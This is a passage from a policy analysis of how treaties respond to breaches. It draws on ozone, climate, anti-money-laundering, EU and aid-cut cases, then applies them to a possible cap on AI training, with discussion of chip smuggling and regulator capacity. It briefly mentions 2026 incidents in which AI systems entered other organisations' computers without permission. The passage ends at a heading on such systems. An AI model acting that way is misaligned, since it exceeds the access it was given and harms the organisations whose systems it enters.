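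The parties became more specific in 1998. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26* gives Russia's CFC consumption as 20,990 tonnes in 1995 and 12,345 tonnes in 1996, weighted by the damage each substance does to the ozone layer. In October 1998 Russia had signed a "Special Initiative" with funders to close its production, and it now promised to end CFC production by 1 June 2000. The parties used all three items on their list at once. They said that as long as Russia met its commitments, they would treat it like a party in good standing and continue assistance under item A. Under item B, they cautioned Russia that if it missed its deadlines, they would consider measures under item C, including steps to stop the supply of CFCs.

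Russia then missed its targets for both 1999 and 2000. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIII/17*, Russia stopped importing and exporting the substances on 1 March 2000 and closed CFC production on 20 December 2000. In that 2001 decision, the parties noted the missed targets and recommended that international funding continue, but suspended nothing. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIV/35* states that Russia's data for 2001 confirmed a complete phase-out.

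Russia therefore returned to compliance, but almost five years late, about the delay it had requested. The other parties had refused to grant that delay formally. This kept the original deadline in force for everyone else and let the parties treat each late year as a breach that Russia had to explain. Sand warns that generous exemptions can undermine a treaty's credibility.

Neither theory fully explains the result. RFE/RL's *Russia* (1997) reported that Russia's economic crisis had already helped to halve its CFC consumption. The chair of the expert panel's working group had expected a delay of up to four years if Russia received no money, so it is hard to argue that the aid made the phase-out faster. The panel noted that doing nothing might speed up the phase-out by driving companies out of business, but that thousands of jobs would be lost across the region. The most likely effect of the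 aid was to let Russia replace its old technology with fewer company closures.

The pressure probably had more effect on reporting and exports, where Russia's conduct changed within months of the Vienna decision. Its effect on production is harder to judge, because Russia signed the agreement to close its factories in the same year that the parties threatened it with item C. This record does not fully support Tallberg's claim that threats solved the problem. Werksman thought the GEF's investment would probably matter more to Russia than the loosely worded trade restrictions. If he was right, the parties' strongest threat was to delay the money, a threat they could make without cancelling the projects.

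### Kyoto's two branches

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 separated help from penalties more sharply. It limited industrialised states' greenhouse gas emissions from 2008 to 2012, and a state that emitted less than its limit could sell its spare allowances to another. The protocol's compliance committee had two branches. The facilitative branch gave advice, arranged technical and financial help, and warned states that seemed likely to miss their targets. The enforcement branch decided whether an industrialised state had broken its main duties and applied consequences that the parties had fixed in advance.

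The Kyoto Protocol's enforcement branch could suspend a state from emissions trading for failing to keep a reliable inventory of its emissions. This both penalised the state and protected buyers, since an allowance is worth little if nobody knows how much the seller has emitted. A state that exceeded its emissions limit had to make up the excess, plus 30 per cent, in the next period and could not sell allowances in the meantime.

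Which branch handled a case depended largely on which rule the state had broken. A faulty inventory went to the enforcement branch even if the government had been trying to produce a good one. Assigning cases this way is quicker than investigating motives, but it risks punishing a state for a weakness it did not choose.

### Greece

Greece was the first state to lose its trading rights. Expert reviewers found that its inventory system had deteriorated after the work passed to a new technical team, and they doubted that the arrangements and the staff's expertise were adequate. In April 2008 the enforcement branch found Greece in breach, suspended it from emissions trading and the protocol's other market mechanisms, and required a plan for repairing the system. Greece reorganised the work, reviewers examined the result, and the branch restored Greece's rights that November.

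The immediate cause of Greece's bad inventory was administrative. Nothing suggests that the failure was deliberate, but a government with Greece's resources could have managed the handover better, so low priority probably contributed. The suspension removed Greece's access to a market but left the inventory team its staff and budget. Greece also kept the reviewers' advice on what was wrong and could show them the repaired system.

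The deadline and the loss of trading rights probably made ministers attend to a technical office they had neglected. The reviewers also helped by telling Greece exactly what to fix. The repair was cheap compared with cutting emissions, so the case is weak evidence about what suspension can do when compliance is expensive. It does show that a suspension need not harm the office that has to fix the problem.

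### Canada

Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but they rose, and from 2006 its government said openly that it would not meet the target. Missing it would have been a deliberate breach, because Canada had a capable administration and could have bought allowances to cover the gap. The environment minister, Peter Kent, put the cost at about 14 billion Canadian dollars.

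Canada gave notice in December 2011 that it was leaving the Kyoto Protocol, and the withdrawal took effect a year later, before the final accounts for 2008 to 2012 were due. The enforcement branch therefore never ruled on Canada's missed target or withheld any benefits because of it. Advice from the facilitative branch would have been of little use to a government that had already decided to leave, and Canada did not return to compliance.

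The Kyoto Protocol's 30 per cent penalty was a weak threat even before Canada left, because it would have reduced Canada's emissions allowance for a later period in which Canada did not intend to accept a limit. Canada's government apparently thought future cooperation under the protocol was worth less than the allowances would have cost.

Werksman points out that Russia could also have withdrawn from the ozone treaties after a notice period, but that leaving would have been awkward. Parties to the Montreal Protocol may not trade in the controlled substances with non-parties, so Russia could have lost a potentially lucrative market in developing countries, along with trade in some products that contained the chemicals. It also depended heavily on the goodwill of the industrialised states that supported the treaty. The Kyoto Protocol, from which Canada withdrew, had no comparable trade ban,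 and Canada did not need foreign money to run its environment ministry.

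## When suspension deters and when it destroys capacity

Greece lost its trading rights under the Kyoto Protocol but kept the staff who could repair its inventory. A suspension that also took away their salaries would have put more pressure on ministers but made the repair harder. Two simple models with illustrative numbers separate these effects.

### What a government expects to lose

Suppose a government would gain *g* by breaking an agreement once. The other parties detect the breach with probability *p*. If they do, they withdraw benefits worth *b* to the government in each period, starting in the next period and continuing for *T* periods. Let δ be the discount factor, as in the tariff game. The breach does not pay if

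*p* · *b* · δ(1 − δᵀ)/(1 − δ) ≥ *g*

The part of the formula after *b* adds up the discounted periods of suspension. If *p* is 0.5, *b* is 1 and δ is 0.95, four periods add up to about 3.52. The government has an even chance of losing them, so the threat deters any breach worth up to about 1.76 periods of benefits. A permanent suspension adds up to 19 and deters breaches worth up to 9.5. No suspension of these benefits, however long, would deter a breach worth 10, so the parties would need another penalty.

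Better detection is a good substitute for a longer suspension. If the parties were certain to detect a breach, a four-period suspension would deter breaches with gains of up to 3.52. Doubling the suspension to eight periods without improving detection would deter only those with gains of up to 3.2, because later periods count for less.

In this model, *b* is the value of the benefits to the government, which may differ from their value to the public. A leader who cares little about university research will not mind much if researchers lose their computing time. Like the tariff game, the model covers only deliberate breaches.

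### What a willing state loses

In the second model, a state always tries to comply. It succeeds in 90 per cent of periods with assistance and 60 per cent without. Each period is independent of the last, and the state must comply for several periods in a row before the other parties restore its benefits.

| | With assistance | Without assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Expected breaches in four periods | 0.4 | 1.6 |
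| Chance of four periods with no breach | 66% | 13% |
| Expected wait for two compliant periods in a row | 2.3 periods | 4.4 periods |
| Expected wait for four compliant periods in a row | 5.2 periods | 16.8 periods |

The expected wait for two compliant periods in a row is (1 + *q*)/*q*², where *q* is the chance of complying in any one period. It rises quickly as *q* falls because every breach restarts the count.

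The state breached because its administration was weak. Suspension weakens the administration further, and the breaches that follow keep the suspension in place. Before it achieves two compliant periods in a row, the state commits about 1.8 further breaches on average, compared with 0.2 if it had kept its assistance. The other parties may see this record as bad faith.

The model may understate the problem, because it assumes the state's ability stays at 60 per cent. If unpaid inspectors find other jobs and its ability drops to 40 per cent, the expected wait almost doubles, to 8.75 periods, and restoring the money will not bring the inspectors back at once. But the state may find another donor or pay for the work itself, and then its ability recovers.

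The parties can avoid the trap by setting a condition that the state can meet without the suspended help. The Global Environment Facility did this when it asked Russia for answers about its exports before releasing money for its factories. A stricter condition can prolong the suspension. In the table, requiring four compliant periods instead of two makes the unassisted state wait almost four times as long.

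### How sure the parties need to be

The parties seldom know whether a breach was deliberate, so they have to act on an estimate of how likely that is. Suppose that suspending compliance assistance would prevent *D* later breaches if the first was deliberate, and cause *C* additional breaches if it was involuntary. If all breaches do equal harm, suspension reduces the expected harm from breaches only when the chance that the first was deliberate exceeds *C*/(*C* + *D*).

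In the second model, a four-period suspension causes 1.2 additional breaches. If it would prevent 2.4 breaches by a deliberate violator, the parties should suspend once they think the chance that the breach was deliberate is above one-third. If it would prevent only 0.6, the threshold rises to two-thirds. For a general benefit, *C* is close to zero, so the parties risk little if they are wrong about the cause, although they would still penalise a government that had done its best.

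Punishing every breach alike would also weaken deterrence, because a government that expects to be punished even if it tries to comply has less reason to try. With assistance, a state that tries to comply still breaches in 10 per cent of periods, and the parties detect half of those breaches. Trying to comply therefore lowers its risk of suspension from 50 per cent to 5 per cent instead of to zero, and a four-period suspension deters gains of up to 1.59 instead of 1.76. Without assistance, the same effort lowers the risk only to 20 per cent, and the suspension deters gains of only up to 1.06.

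Caution also weakens deterrence. If the parties recognised only half of the deliberate breaches they detected, a cheat's risk of suspension would fall to 25 per cent, and they would need to suspend benefits for about nine periods, instead of four, to deter the same breaches.

Giving the state time to correct the breach can reveal more about its intent. Under the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the governing board may curtail or suspend assistance to a state that fails to correct a breach fully within a reasonable time. *IAEA Safeguards Sanctions*, by Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat, describes the agency's specific sanctions as suspending, ending or even withdrawing nuclear assistance.

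### The measured cost of a warning

Money laundering controls provide unusually good data on what states lose when others mark them as deficient. The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to set standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It evaluates countries' laws and institutions and publishes two lists three times a year. The "black list" contains countries that have made too little progress and are not cooperating. The "grey list" contains countries that have serious weaknesses but have committed to fixing them.

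Grey-listing works through banks, which treat a listed country as a greater risk and may check its payments more closely, reduce its credit or end their relationships with its banks. The listing itself does not restrict any transaction. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, studied 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the list, and found that banking and capital inflows fell by between 1.3 and 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $10 billion a quarter, that is a fall of $130–260 million.

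Countries are listed because their controls are weak, and that weakness could drive investors away on its own. Lagarda and Verastegui therefore also compared flows just before and just after publication, when the underlying controls would hardly have changed. Inflows dropped by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, also found a large fall. Several older studies had found little or no effect, which Lagarda and Verastegui attribute partly to annual data that obscured the timing of listing. Their own data cover only formal channels, and some of the lost inflows may have moved to informal transfers or cryptocurrency.

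Removal from the list brought back only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost flows, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. Because part of the loss outlasts the listing, the threat of being listed is stronger than its official length alone would make it. In the first model, if half of the loss never came back, a four-period suspension would deter violations with gains of up to 5.6 instead of 1.76. But incomplete recovery also gives a country already on the list less reason to reform.

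The effects are concentrated in emerging and developing economies. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research by De Koker and colleagues that associates grey-listing with lower development aid and less lending from international institutions. A warning that works through private banks can therefore coincide with a loss of public assistance that nobody has formally suspended. They also cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of "superficial compliance", where they bear real economic costs for reforms that change little.

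This research measures the size of the penalty, *b* in the first model. Lagarda and Verastegui do not test whether listing reduces money laundering. A government might respond to the loss by passing the laws that evaluators look for while leaving its financial police as understaffed as before.

### Who pays when the EU suspends money

The European Union has tried to keep a suspension from harming people who had no part in the breach. Under *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2020/2092* (2020), governments in the Council can suspend EU funds when a member's breaches of the rule of law threaten the EU budget. Article 5(2) requires the member's government to keep paying the final recipients of those funds, such as farmers, companies and charities. The government then has to find the money elsewhere, so the recipients should lose nothing.

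Civic Space Watch (2022) objects that this makes the government whose conduct led to the suspension solely responsible for paying the recipients, even though it may have little sympathy for some of them.

The duty to honour existing payments does not protect grants that have not yet been awarded. In December 2022 the Council suspended about 6.3 billion euros of commitments to Hungary and barred new EU commitments to the public-interest trusts that ran many Hungarian universities. Researchers at those universities could no longer receive new grants under programmes such as Horizon Europe.

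This kind of protection would be least useful when the suspended benefit is compliance assistance to a poor state. Hungary can pay a farmer from its national budget while it argues with the Council, but a government that needs foreign money to employ its inspectors cannot keep paying them once that money stops. To keep the inspectors at work, the other parties would have to pay them directly or through a body that the government does not control.

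### What happened when aid stopped in 2025

The Trump administration said it cut American aid in 2025 to eliminate waste and concentrate on national interests. The cuts were not penalties for breaking a treaty, and many states lost assistance without having been accused of anything. The results are therefore evidence about capacity, as in the second model, but not about deterrence.

*Old threats anew* cites a US government count in which about 6,780 of 7,510 awards by the US Agency for International Development (USAID) had ended by March 2026. Other donors also made cuts, and official aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.3 per cent in 2025.

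Some of this money had helped states meet a treaty duty. The International Health Regulations require their parties to maintain capacities such as disease surveillance and laboratories. *Progress on International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities* explains that states are also legally required to assess themselves every year, and that they rate fifteen capacities on a scale from 1 to 5. Bartolini's *Failure of Core Capacities Under the WHO International Health Regulations* cites 2019 figures indicating that about two-thirds of the parties were already failing to take the required measures because their preparedness was low or moderate.

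In March 2025, the World Health Organization (WHO) asked its country offices about the effects of aid cuts by all donors. WHO's *The impact of suspensions and reductions in health official development assistance* (2025) reports that about two-thirds of the 105 offices that answered the question on surveillance said the cuts had already disrupted it. Among 65 offices that described effects on data systems, 48 per cent reported disruption to surveillance and emergency management systems. Of 76 offices that described effects on health workers, 53 per cent reported job losses and 18 per cent disrupted training. Nobody verified the answers, which describe a few weeks early in the cuts.

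*The need to strengthen laboratory leadership, systems, and networks* reports an unpublished assessment of thirty African countries. More than half relied on donors for core laboratory operations, and half could not have kept services going for more than three months without outside support. If a suspension lasted a year, such a country would lose much of its laboratory capacity well before the end.

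A 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo suggests what the damage might lead to. Health authorities confirmed it in mid-May, after the virus had probably been spreading for several weeks. Between 2017 and 2019, the median time to detect an outbreak in WHO's African region was eight days, according to *The cost of blind spots* (Mirugwe, 2026). USAID had previously paid for community surveillance in the east of the country and for moving samples to laboratories. But the region was also at war, and the first tests were designed for a more common form of the virus, so both may also have delayed detection. Mirugwe calls the evidence circumstantial and knows of no comparison of detection there before and after the cuts.

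Countries that receive more aid do not always have more capacity. *Financing fragility and pandemic preparedness in Central Asia* reports that Kazakhstan received the least health aid in its region but began with the highest preparedness scores. The countries with the most volatile outside funding did not score higher than the rest. Kazakhstan's score fell from 88 in 2021 to 67 in 2023, while aid to the region was declining and its domestic health spending remained fairly stable. The scores are self-assessments from a handful of countries, so we can't tell from them how much of the fall came from the decline in aid. Even so, the drop from 90 to 60 per cent in the second model might be much smaller in a state with money of its own.

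The United States also withdrew aid that helped other states meet their obligations to it. Freedom Collaborative's *The loss of ILAB grants could undermine decades of progress* lists several labour programmes tied to American trade agreements, including one on union democracy in Mexico. Solidarity Center's *ILAB Lawsuit* (2025) records that one research organisation that sued over the cuts had held agreements worth close to $60 million to help Mexico enforce its labour laws. About $17 million of that was unspent in March 2025. The same administration awarded $23.4 million to other organisations for similar work, which the US Department of Labor described as "holding Mexico accountable to its labor commitments". Although the administration had little enthusiasm for foreign aid, it still paid a treaty partner's enforcement costs because weak enforcement in Mexico hurt American companies.

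Indonesia lost American money for fighting wildlife crime around the time that President Prabowo Subianto cut the environment ministry's budget by 30 per cent. Mongabay's *Wildlife crime crackdown in jeopardy worldwide after US funding cuts* (2025) cites an Indonesian specialist who said that private conservation groups often supply the first intelligence about wildlife crime, which police and forestry officials then follow up. The country had about one-sixth of the rangers it needed for its protected rainforests. If wildlife enforcement failed, both cuts would have contributed, and an outsider could hardly tell how much of the blame belonged to foreign donors and how much to the Indonesian government.

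### Does protected help reward a breach?

Enforcement theorists have good reason to distrust a promise that help will continue whatever a state does. One problem is moral hazard, in which people take less care to avoid a risk because they are protected from its consequences. If a state expects more help after each breach, it may put off hiring its own inspectors or even breach to get that help.

This could happen in the first model. Suppose a breach is worth 1.5 to the government, and a four-period suspension of other benefits would normally deter it. If the parties also respond to every breach they detect with additional help worth 1, the government has an even chance of receiving that help. The breach is then worth about 2, more than the 1.76 the government expects to lose, so it would gain by breaching.

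The reward in this example comes from the increase in help after the breach. If the state had received the same help all along, it would have gained nothing by breaching. The parties could therefore fix the amount in advance, based on the state's needs, and start paying before anything goes wrong. They could still send more experts after an honest failure, but would do better to give help that a cheating state would not want, such as auditors with access to its records. Guaranteed help could still make a government less willing to raise its own money, and the parties could limit this by requiring it to pay a growing share.

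Aid can also be fungible, meaning that a government can use aid given for one purpose to free its own money for another. Suppose a government planned to spend $10 million on inspectors and receives $6 million for the same purpose. If it cuts its own contribution to $4 million, it employs as many inspectors as it had planned and has $6 million to spend on roads or soldiers. The aid in effect pays for those, even though the donor believes it is paying for compliance. Exempting this aid from suspension would give up a penalty without adding to the government's capacity to comply.

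Fungibility weakens the case against suspension for the same reason. If the donor withdrew the $6 million, a willing government could move its own money back and keep every inspector, so there would be no capacity trap. The objection therefore depends on how quickly governments can and do replace lost aid. In WHO's survey, 32 per cent of the 75 offices that described financial responses reported an increase in domestic public funds for health, while 44 per cent reported money from other donors. Only 12 per cent of 78 offices said that governments were paying part of health workers' salaries. This is strong evidence that governments did not fully replace the aid in the first weeks, at least in poorer countries, but they may have replaced more later.

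Over longer periods, governments may substitute donors' money for some of their own spending. Mirugwe reports that governments in sub-Saharan Africa have spent about 7.2 per cent of their budgets on health, compared with an average of 12.4 per cent in other regions. Donors' money may have let them spend less, or donors may have gone where governments were already spending little. Parties to a treaty can check for substitution directly by asking for the inspectorate's full budget each year. They can also provide help that is harder to divert to other uses, such as software or visiting experts, although a government can still cut its own spending in response.

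The last objection is that every benefit the parties exempt from suspension makes the penalty smaller. If compliance assistance makes up a quarter of what the government values, exempting it lowers *b* from 1 to 0.75. A four-period suspension then deters gains of up to about 1.32 instead of 1.76, and a permanent suspension deters gains of up to 7.1 instead of 9.5. For small gains, extending the suspension from four periods to six more than makes up the difference. But no extension would deter a breach worth 8, which only the permanent loss of all benefits would have deterred.

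The exemption's overall effect on deterrence also depends on what the assistance does. If it pays for registries or inspections whose results reach the other parties, withdrawing it makes later breaches harder to detect. Suppose withdrawal cut the chance of detection from 50 to 37.5 per cent. The threat of losing all benefits would then deter no more than the threat of losing three-quarters of them with detection still at 50 per cent. This argument does not apply to the first breach, which the state commits while the assistance is still in place, or to assistance whose results only the violator's own government sees.

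## Which explanation fits breaches of AI limits

A breach of a training cap could come from a government, a company, a smuggler, a disputed definition or an AI system acting without permission. The state would be responsible in every case, even if its government knew nothing about the breach.

No cap is in force yet, so the closest evidence comes from American controls on AI chips, the European Union's AI Act and several incidents in 2026 in which AI systems entered other organisations' computers without permission.

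### Signs of a government's intent

The other parties can observe how a government handles information, inspectors and offers of help, but each sign can mislead.

| What the government does | What it suggests | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the training or lies about it | Deliberate breach | A company may have deceived the government too |
| Reports the breach itself | Involuntary breach | It may expect a leak, or admit a small breach to hide a larger one |
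| Admits inspectors promptly | Involuntary breach | It may have moved the chips first |
| Uses the help it is offered | Involuntary breach | Equipment and training are useful to a cheat as well |

Concealment is the strongest sign of a deliberate breach, but only if the government did the concealing. American prosecutors allege that people from the server maker Super Micro sold about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers to a company in Bangkok, and that the servers went to China instead. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, the accused used a hair dryer to move stickers from genuine products to dummy servers to fool compliance officers. Even if all this is true, it doesn't show what the Thai government knew.

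A treaty can make concealment easier to interpret by banning it. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 33 arms control treaties in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* and found seven bans on concealment, all in treaties between two states. Under such a ban, hiding a data centre from satellites would itself be a breach, so the other parties would not have to prove that anyone had trained a model there.

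Refusing help also suggests that a government does not want to comply, because one that did would have little reason to turn down free training for its inspectors. The EU's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, has treated companies similarly. In August 2026 it sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined its informal talks on compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. But a government may have an innocent reason to refuse, such as a suspicion that foreign experts would spy. The other parties could test that explanation by offering experts from a country it trusts.

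### A secret government project

Suppose a government orders its own laboratory to train a model above the cap. Enforcement theory predicts this breach when the gain is large and the other parties are unlikely to find out. Managerial theorists would treat it as a rare exception to their theory. To comply, the government only has to refrain from the training, so it cannot blame a shortage of inspectors.

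The most detailed plan for finding such projects comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose researchers want to halt progress towards AI much more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining records of chip sales, monitoring of power use, intelligence gathering, inspections and whistleblowers. Some of these methods could also show why a breach happened. A whistleblower may know who approved the project, and a government would struggle to explain a state data centre full of unregistered chips as an oversight.

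Another party must then be willing to make the accusation. In a challenge inspection, one party demands access because it suspects another of cheating. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that states have tended not to demand one when a great power protects the suspect. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically. An AI agreement led by the United States and China would need automatic inspections even more, because the suspect could itself be a great power.

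Once the parties have established that a government ordered the training, offering help would achieve nothing. They should demand an immediate stop and impose a penalty, such as suspending general benefits. However, a military or intelligence agency may have hidden the project from the leaders who signed the treaty. A short deadline for closing the project would give those leaders a chance to prove that they had not known about it.

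### A company that a capable government protects

Enforcement theory also predicts that capable governments will sometimes tolerate breaches by companies they favour, much as Norway put its oil industry ahead of its emission target. Such a government will probably say that its regulator is overstretched, and this may be partly true. The recent record of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces controls on chip exports, shows how hard it is to tell deliberate tolerance from a lack of capacity.

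There is plenty of evidence that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lacks capacity. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, its head, Kessler (2026), told Congress in July that its enforcement resources were "spread too thin". He asked to increase the enforcement unit's positions from 299 to 669 and its officials abroad from 25 to 65. A year earlier, the *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) reported that agents had an average of 26 cases and 19 further leads each. One officer covers all of South-East Asia and Australia, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge*.

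These officers do most of the checking after a sale. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports 1,840 checks on the users of American exports in 73 countries during the 2025 fiscal year, about 88 per cent of them by officers posted abroad. *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push* (2026) reports that a member of Congress said at a hearing in February 2026 that BIS had been operating with only eleven such officers. If eleven officers did all the checks attributed to officers abroad, each averaged nearly 150 that year, on goods of every kind.

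An agency asking for money has reason to stress its shortages, and some of its former staff give a different explanation. Four unnamed former Commerce officials spoke to CBS News for *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. One said enforcement officers had found suspicious activity at sites in South-East Asia that had received Nvidia chips, and that their directors did nothing. For more than a year after 9 October 2025, the department added no company to the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that need special licences to buy American technology. The department did not respond to CBS's request for comment.

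The halt in Entity List additions looks more like a decision than the result of a staff shortage. A shortage should slow most of an agency's work, but Kessler reported that total penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. BIS also added 142 names to the list in the 2025 fiscal year, just before the additions stopped. Yet the former officials also say that BIS lost up to 50 skilled employees over 18 months and that its chief insisted on approving even the smallest decisions himself. That bottleneck could have stopped the additions without anyone deciding to protect a smuggler.

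The department has also used investigators for other work. *The Atlantic* reported that three or four BIS agents at a time, out of fewer than 200, had served as bodyguards for the commerce secretary. RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026) summarises that report and the department's reply, which confirmed temporary assignments and cited threats against the secretary. The loss was only about 2 per cent of the agents, so it is better evidence of the department's priorities than of its capacity. The department resumed adding to the Entity List on 23 November with Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation since 2024.

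This is a dispute about national law, and no treaty required the United States to act. But the parties to a cap would face a similar puzzle, with less access to former officials. They would learn most from what the inspectors had reported and how the inspectors' superiors responded. A treaty could require each regulator to send its findings to the other parties and to its own ministers at the same time. If ministers received a clear report and did nothing by a fixed deadline, the other parties could treat the breach as deliberate and suspend general benefits, while continuing to support the inspectors.

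### A company or smuggler that escapes a weak regulator

Managerial theory fits best when a company or a smuggler evades a government that is trying to enforce the cap. Chip smuggling gives some idea of how often that might happen. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China, or roughly a third of all the AI computing power in the country. The 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations, most of them not yet proven in court, add up to nearly 300,000. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, also with a very wide range.

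An illegal project would need only a tiny part of this stock. Scher and colleagues propose a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a thousand chips, or about 0.15 per cent of Epoch's central estimate, would reach that cap in about twelve days.

The main uncertainty is how much smuggling has gone unnoticed. Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists have found between 10 and 80 per cent of it, with a middle value of 25 per cent based partly on tax evasion. If the parties to a cap also had a 25 per cent chance of detecting a breach, a four-period suspension in the earlier model would deter only gains worth up to 0.88 periods of benefits, half the limit at a 50 per cent chance of detection.

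Some of the chips pass through countries with much smaller administrations than the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded importing $3.8 billion worth of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion worth. Epoch calls the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling, though it isn't proof, because two customs services can record the same goods differently.

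Smugglers can evade strong administrations too. In October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of a Californian technology company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). If the charges are true, the servers got out of the country that has the most experience with these controls. A state with a handful of inspectors would probably miss some shipments however hard it tried.

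However, the smuggling figures are a poor guide to compliance by China, because China never agreed to the American controls, and Epoch notes that reselling the chips inside China is legal. C4ADS (2026), an American research organisation, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, and that most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. If China joined a cap with a chip registry, it would have a duty to find and register such chips. Failing to do so would be evidence about its intent, especially if the buyers were its own institutions.

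A government that is trying to comply will normally open an investigation, let foreign inspectors see the site and prosecute the company. The best response is to help that government with the tasks it could not do and to penalise the smugglers themselves. Some of these tasks are simple. American officials say that the Bangkok company lacked the data centre capacity to run the servers it had bought. Nvidia rejects the idea that a start-up's ambitious plans are a warning sign, but a small regulator could still compare chip purchases with electricity supply and visit the buyers whose figures did not match.

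### Europe's missing AI authorities

The EU's AI Act provides rare evidence of how quickly states create regulators for AI. Each of the 27 members had to appoint two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025: one to supervise AI systems on the market, and one to oversee the private bodies that certify them. In March 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight countries on the official list of contact points. By 17 June, nine had appointed both authorities, twelve had taken some steps and six had appointed neither, according to a tracker by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks.

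In November, sixteen members had still not met the deadline. Six had named no authority and ten had made only provisional decisions, according to the Greek newspaper *Oikonomikos Tachydromos*, which cites Politico and confirmation from the European Commission.

Lack of money does not explain this record. As of June, Austria and Belgium had appointed no authorities, and France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden still had only proposals or draft laws for some of theirs, while Cyprus, Lithuania and Malta had finished. A state can also miss the deadline and still have a regulator. Spain created a specialised AI agency in 2023 but counted as late because its second authority existed only in a draft law. Hungary had named both by decree, according to the tracker, yet the November report lists it among the six with none.

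The Estonian government's explanation for its delay fits managerial theory. ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework* reports that Justice and Digital Affairs Minister Liisa Pakosta blamed the delay partly on the EU, which had amended its AI laws in the meantime. A frequently revised cap would create the same problem. But Pakosta also said she would prefer a central European authority, so Estonia may have had less reason to hurry.

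EU members often miss deadlines on rules unrelated to AI. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* reported in September 2026 that the Commission had sent warning letters to 18 members over electricity rules, 26 over hydrogen and gas rules, and all 27 over industrial pollution. A missed deadline is therefore weak evidence that a government objects to regulating AI. The EU's existing enforcement ladder suits such delays.

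The AI Office, rather than these national authorities, supervises the most advanced models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its unit for evaluating them had 36 staff when its new powers were due to begin. A training cap would need at least that kind of expertise in every country with a large data centre.

### Disputes over what counts towards the cap

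Three common practices could lead parties to calculate different compute totals for the same model. In distributed training, a developer splits the work between several data centres, perhaps in different countries. In distillation, it trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers, which transfers some of the larger model's ability at much lower cost. In post-training, it trains a model further after pre-training. The table uses invented figures and a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

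| Practice | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|
| Three data centres each do a third of the training | 4 × 10²³ per site: legal | 1.2 × 10²⁴ in total: illegal |
| A small model learns from an older, larger one | 2 × 10²³ for the small model: legal | 5.2 × 10²⁴ with the large model: illegal |
| Post-training follows pre-training | 9 × 10²³ for pre-training: legal | 1.2 × 10²⁴ for both: illegal |

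Managerial theory predicts honest disputes over what rules allow, and these arise even within one government. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, even if the buyer is in another country. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials in the same administration disagreed about whether the rules had ever allowed such sales. Chinese firms may have bought chips without a licence for 18 months before the confirmation.

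Rented computers cause a similar problem. Epoch noted in April that American rules generally allowed Chinese customers to use chips in foreign data centres, and did not count those chips as smuggled. The restrictions of 16 November now cover some of this remote access, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A treaty would have to specify whether China, Malaysia or both were responsible for a Chinese company's training run in Malaysia. If it did not, each government could assume the other was checking.

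Penalties without guidance would do little to prevent honest mistakes. The American government has been moving toward this approach with its exporters. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* describes rising fines alongside a slowdown in official training and outreach, and Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, also finds that the government is engaging less with industry.

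But enforcement theorists are right that a government can exploit an unclear rule. A government is probably acting in good faith if it asked for a ruling before the training began, published its own count and accepted the same method when a rival used it. Its good faith is much more doubtful if it raised its interpretation only after an inspector found the model. The parties need a technical body that can rule quickly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) recommends an expert panel that would meet regularly to revise the threshold as algorithms improve. The same panel could also settle counting disputes. A party that ignored the panel's ruling could no longer claim to have misunderstood the rule.

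The parties could waive the penalty for an honest mistake and still restrict the model. A model above the cap may be dangerous even if everyone acted in good faith, so its developer might have to lock it away until the panel decides.

### AI systems that act without permission

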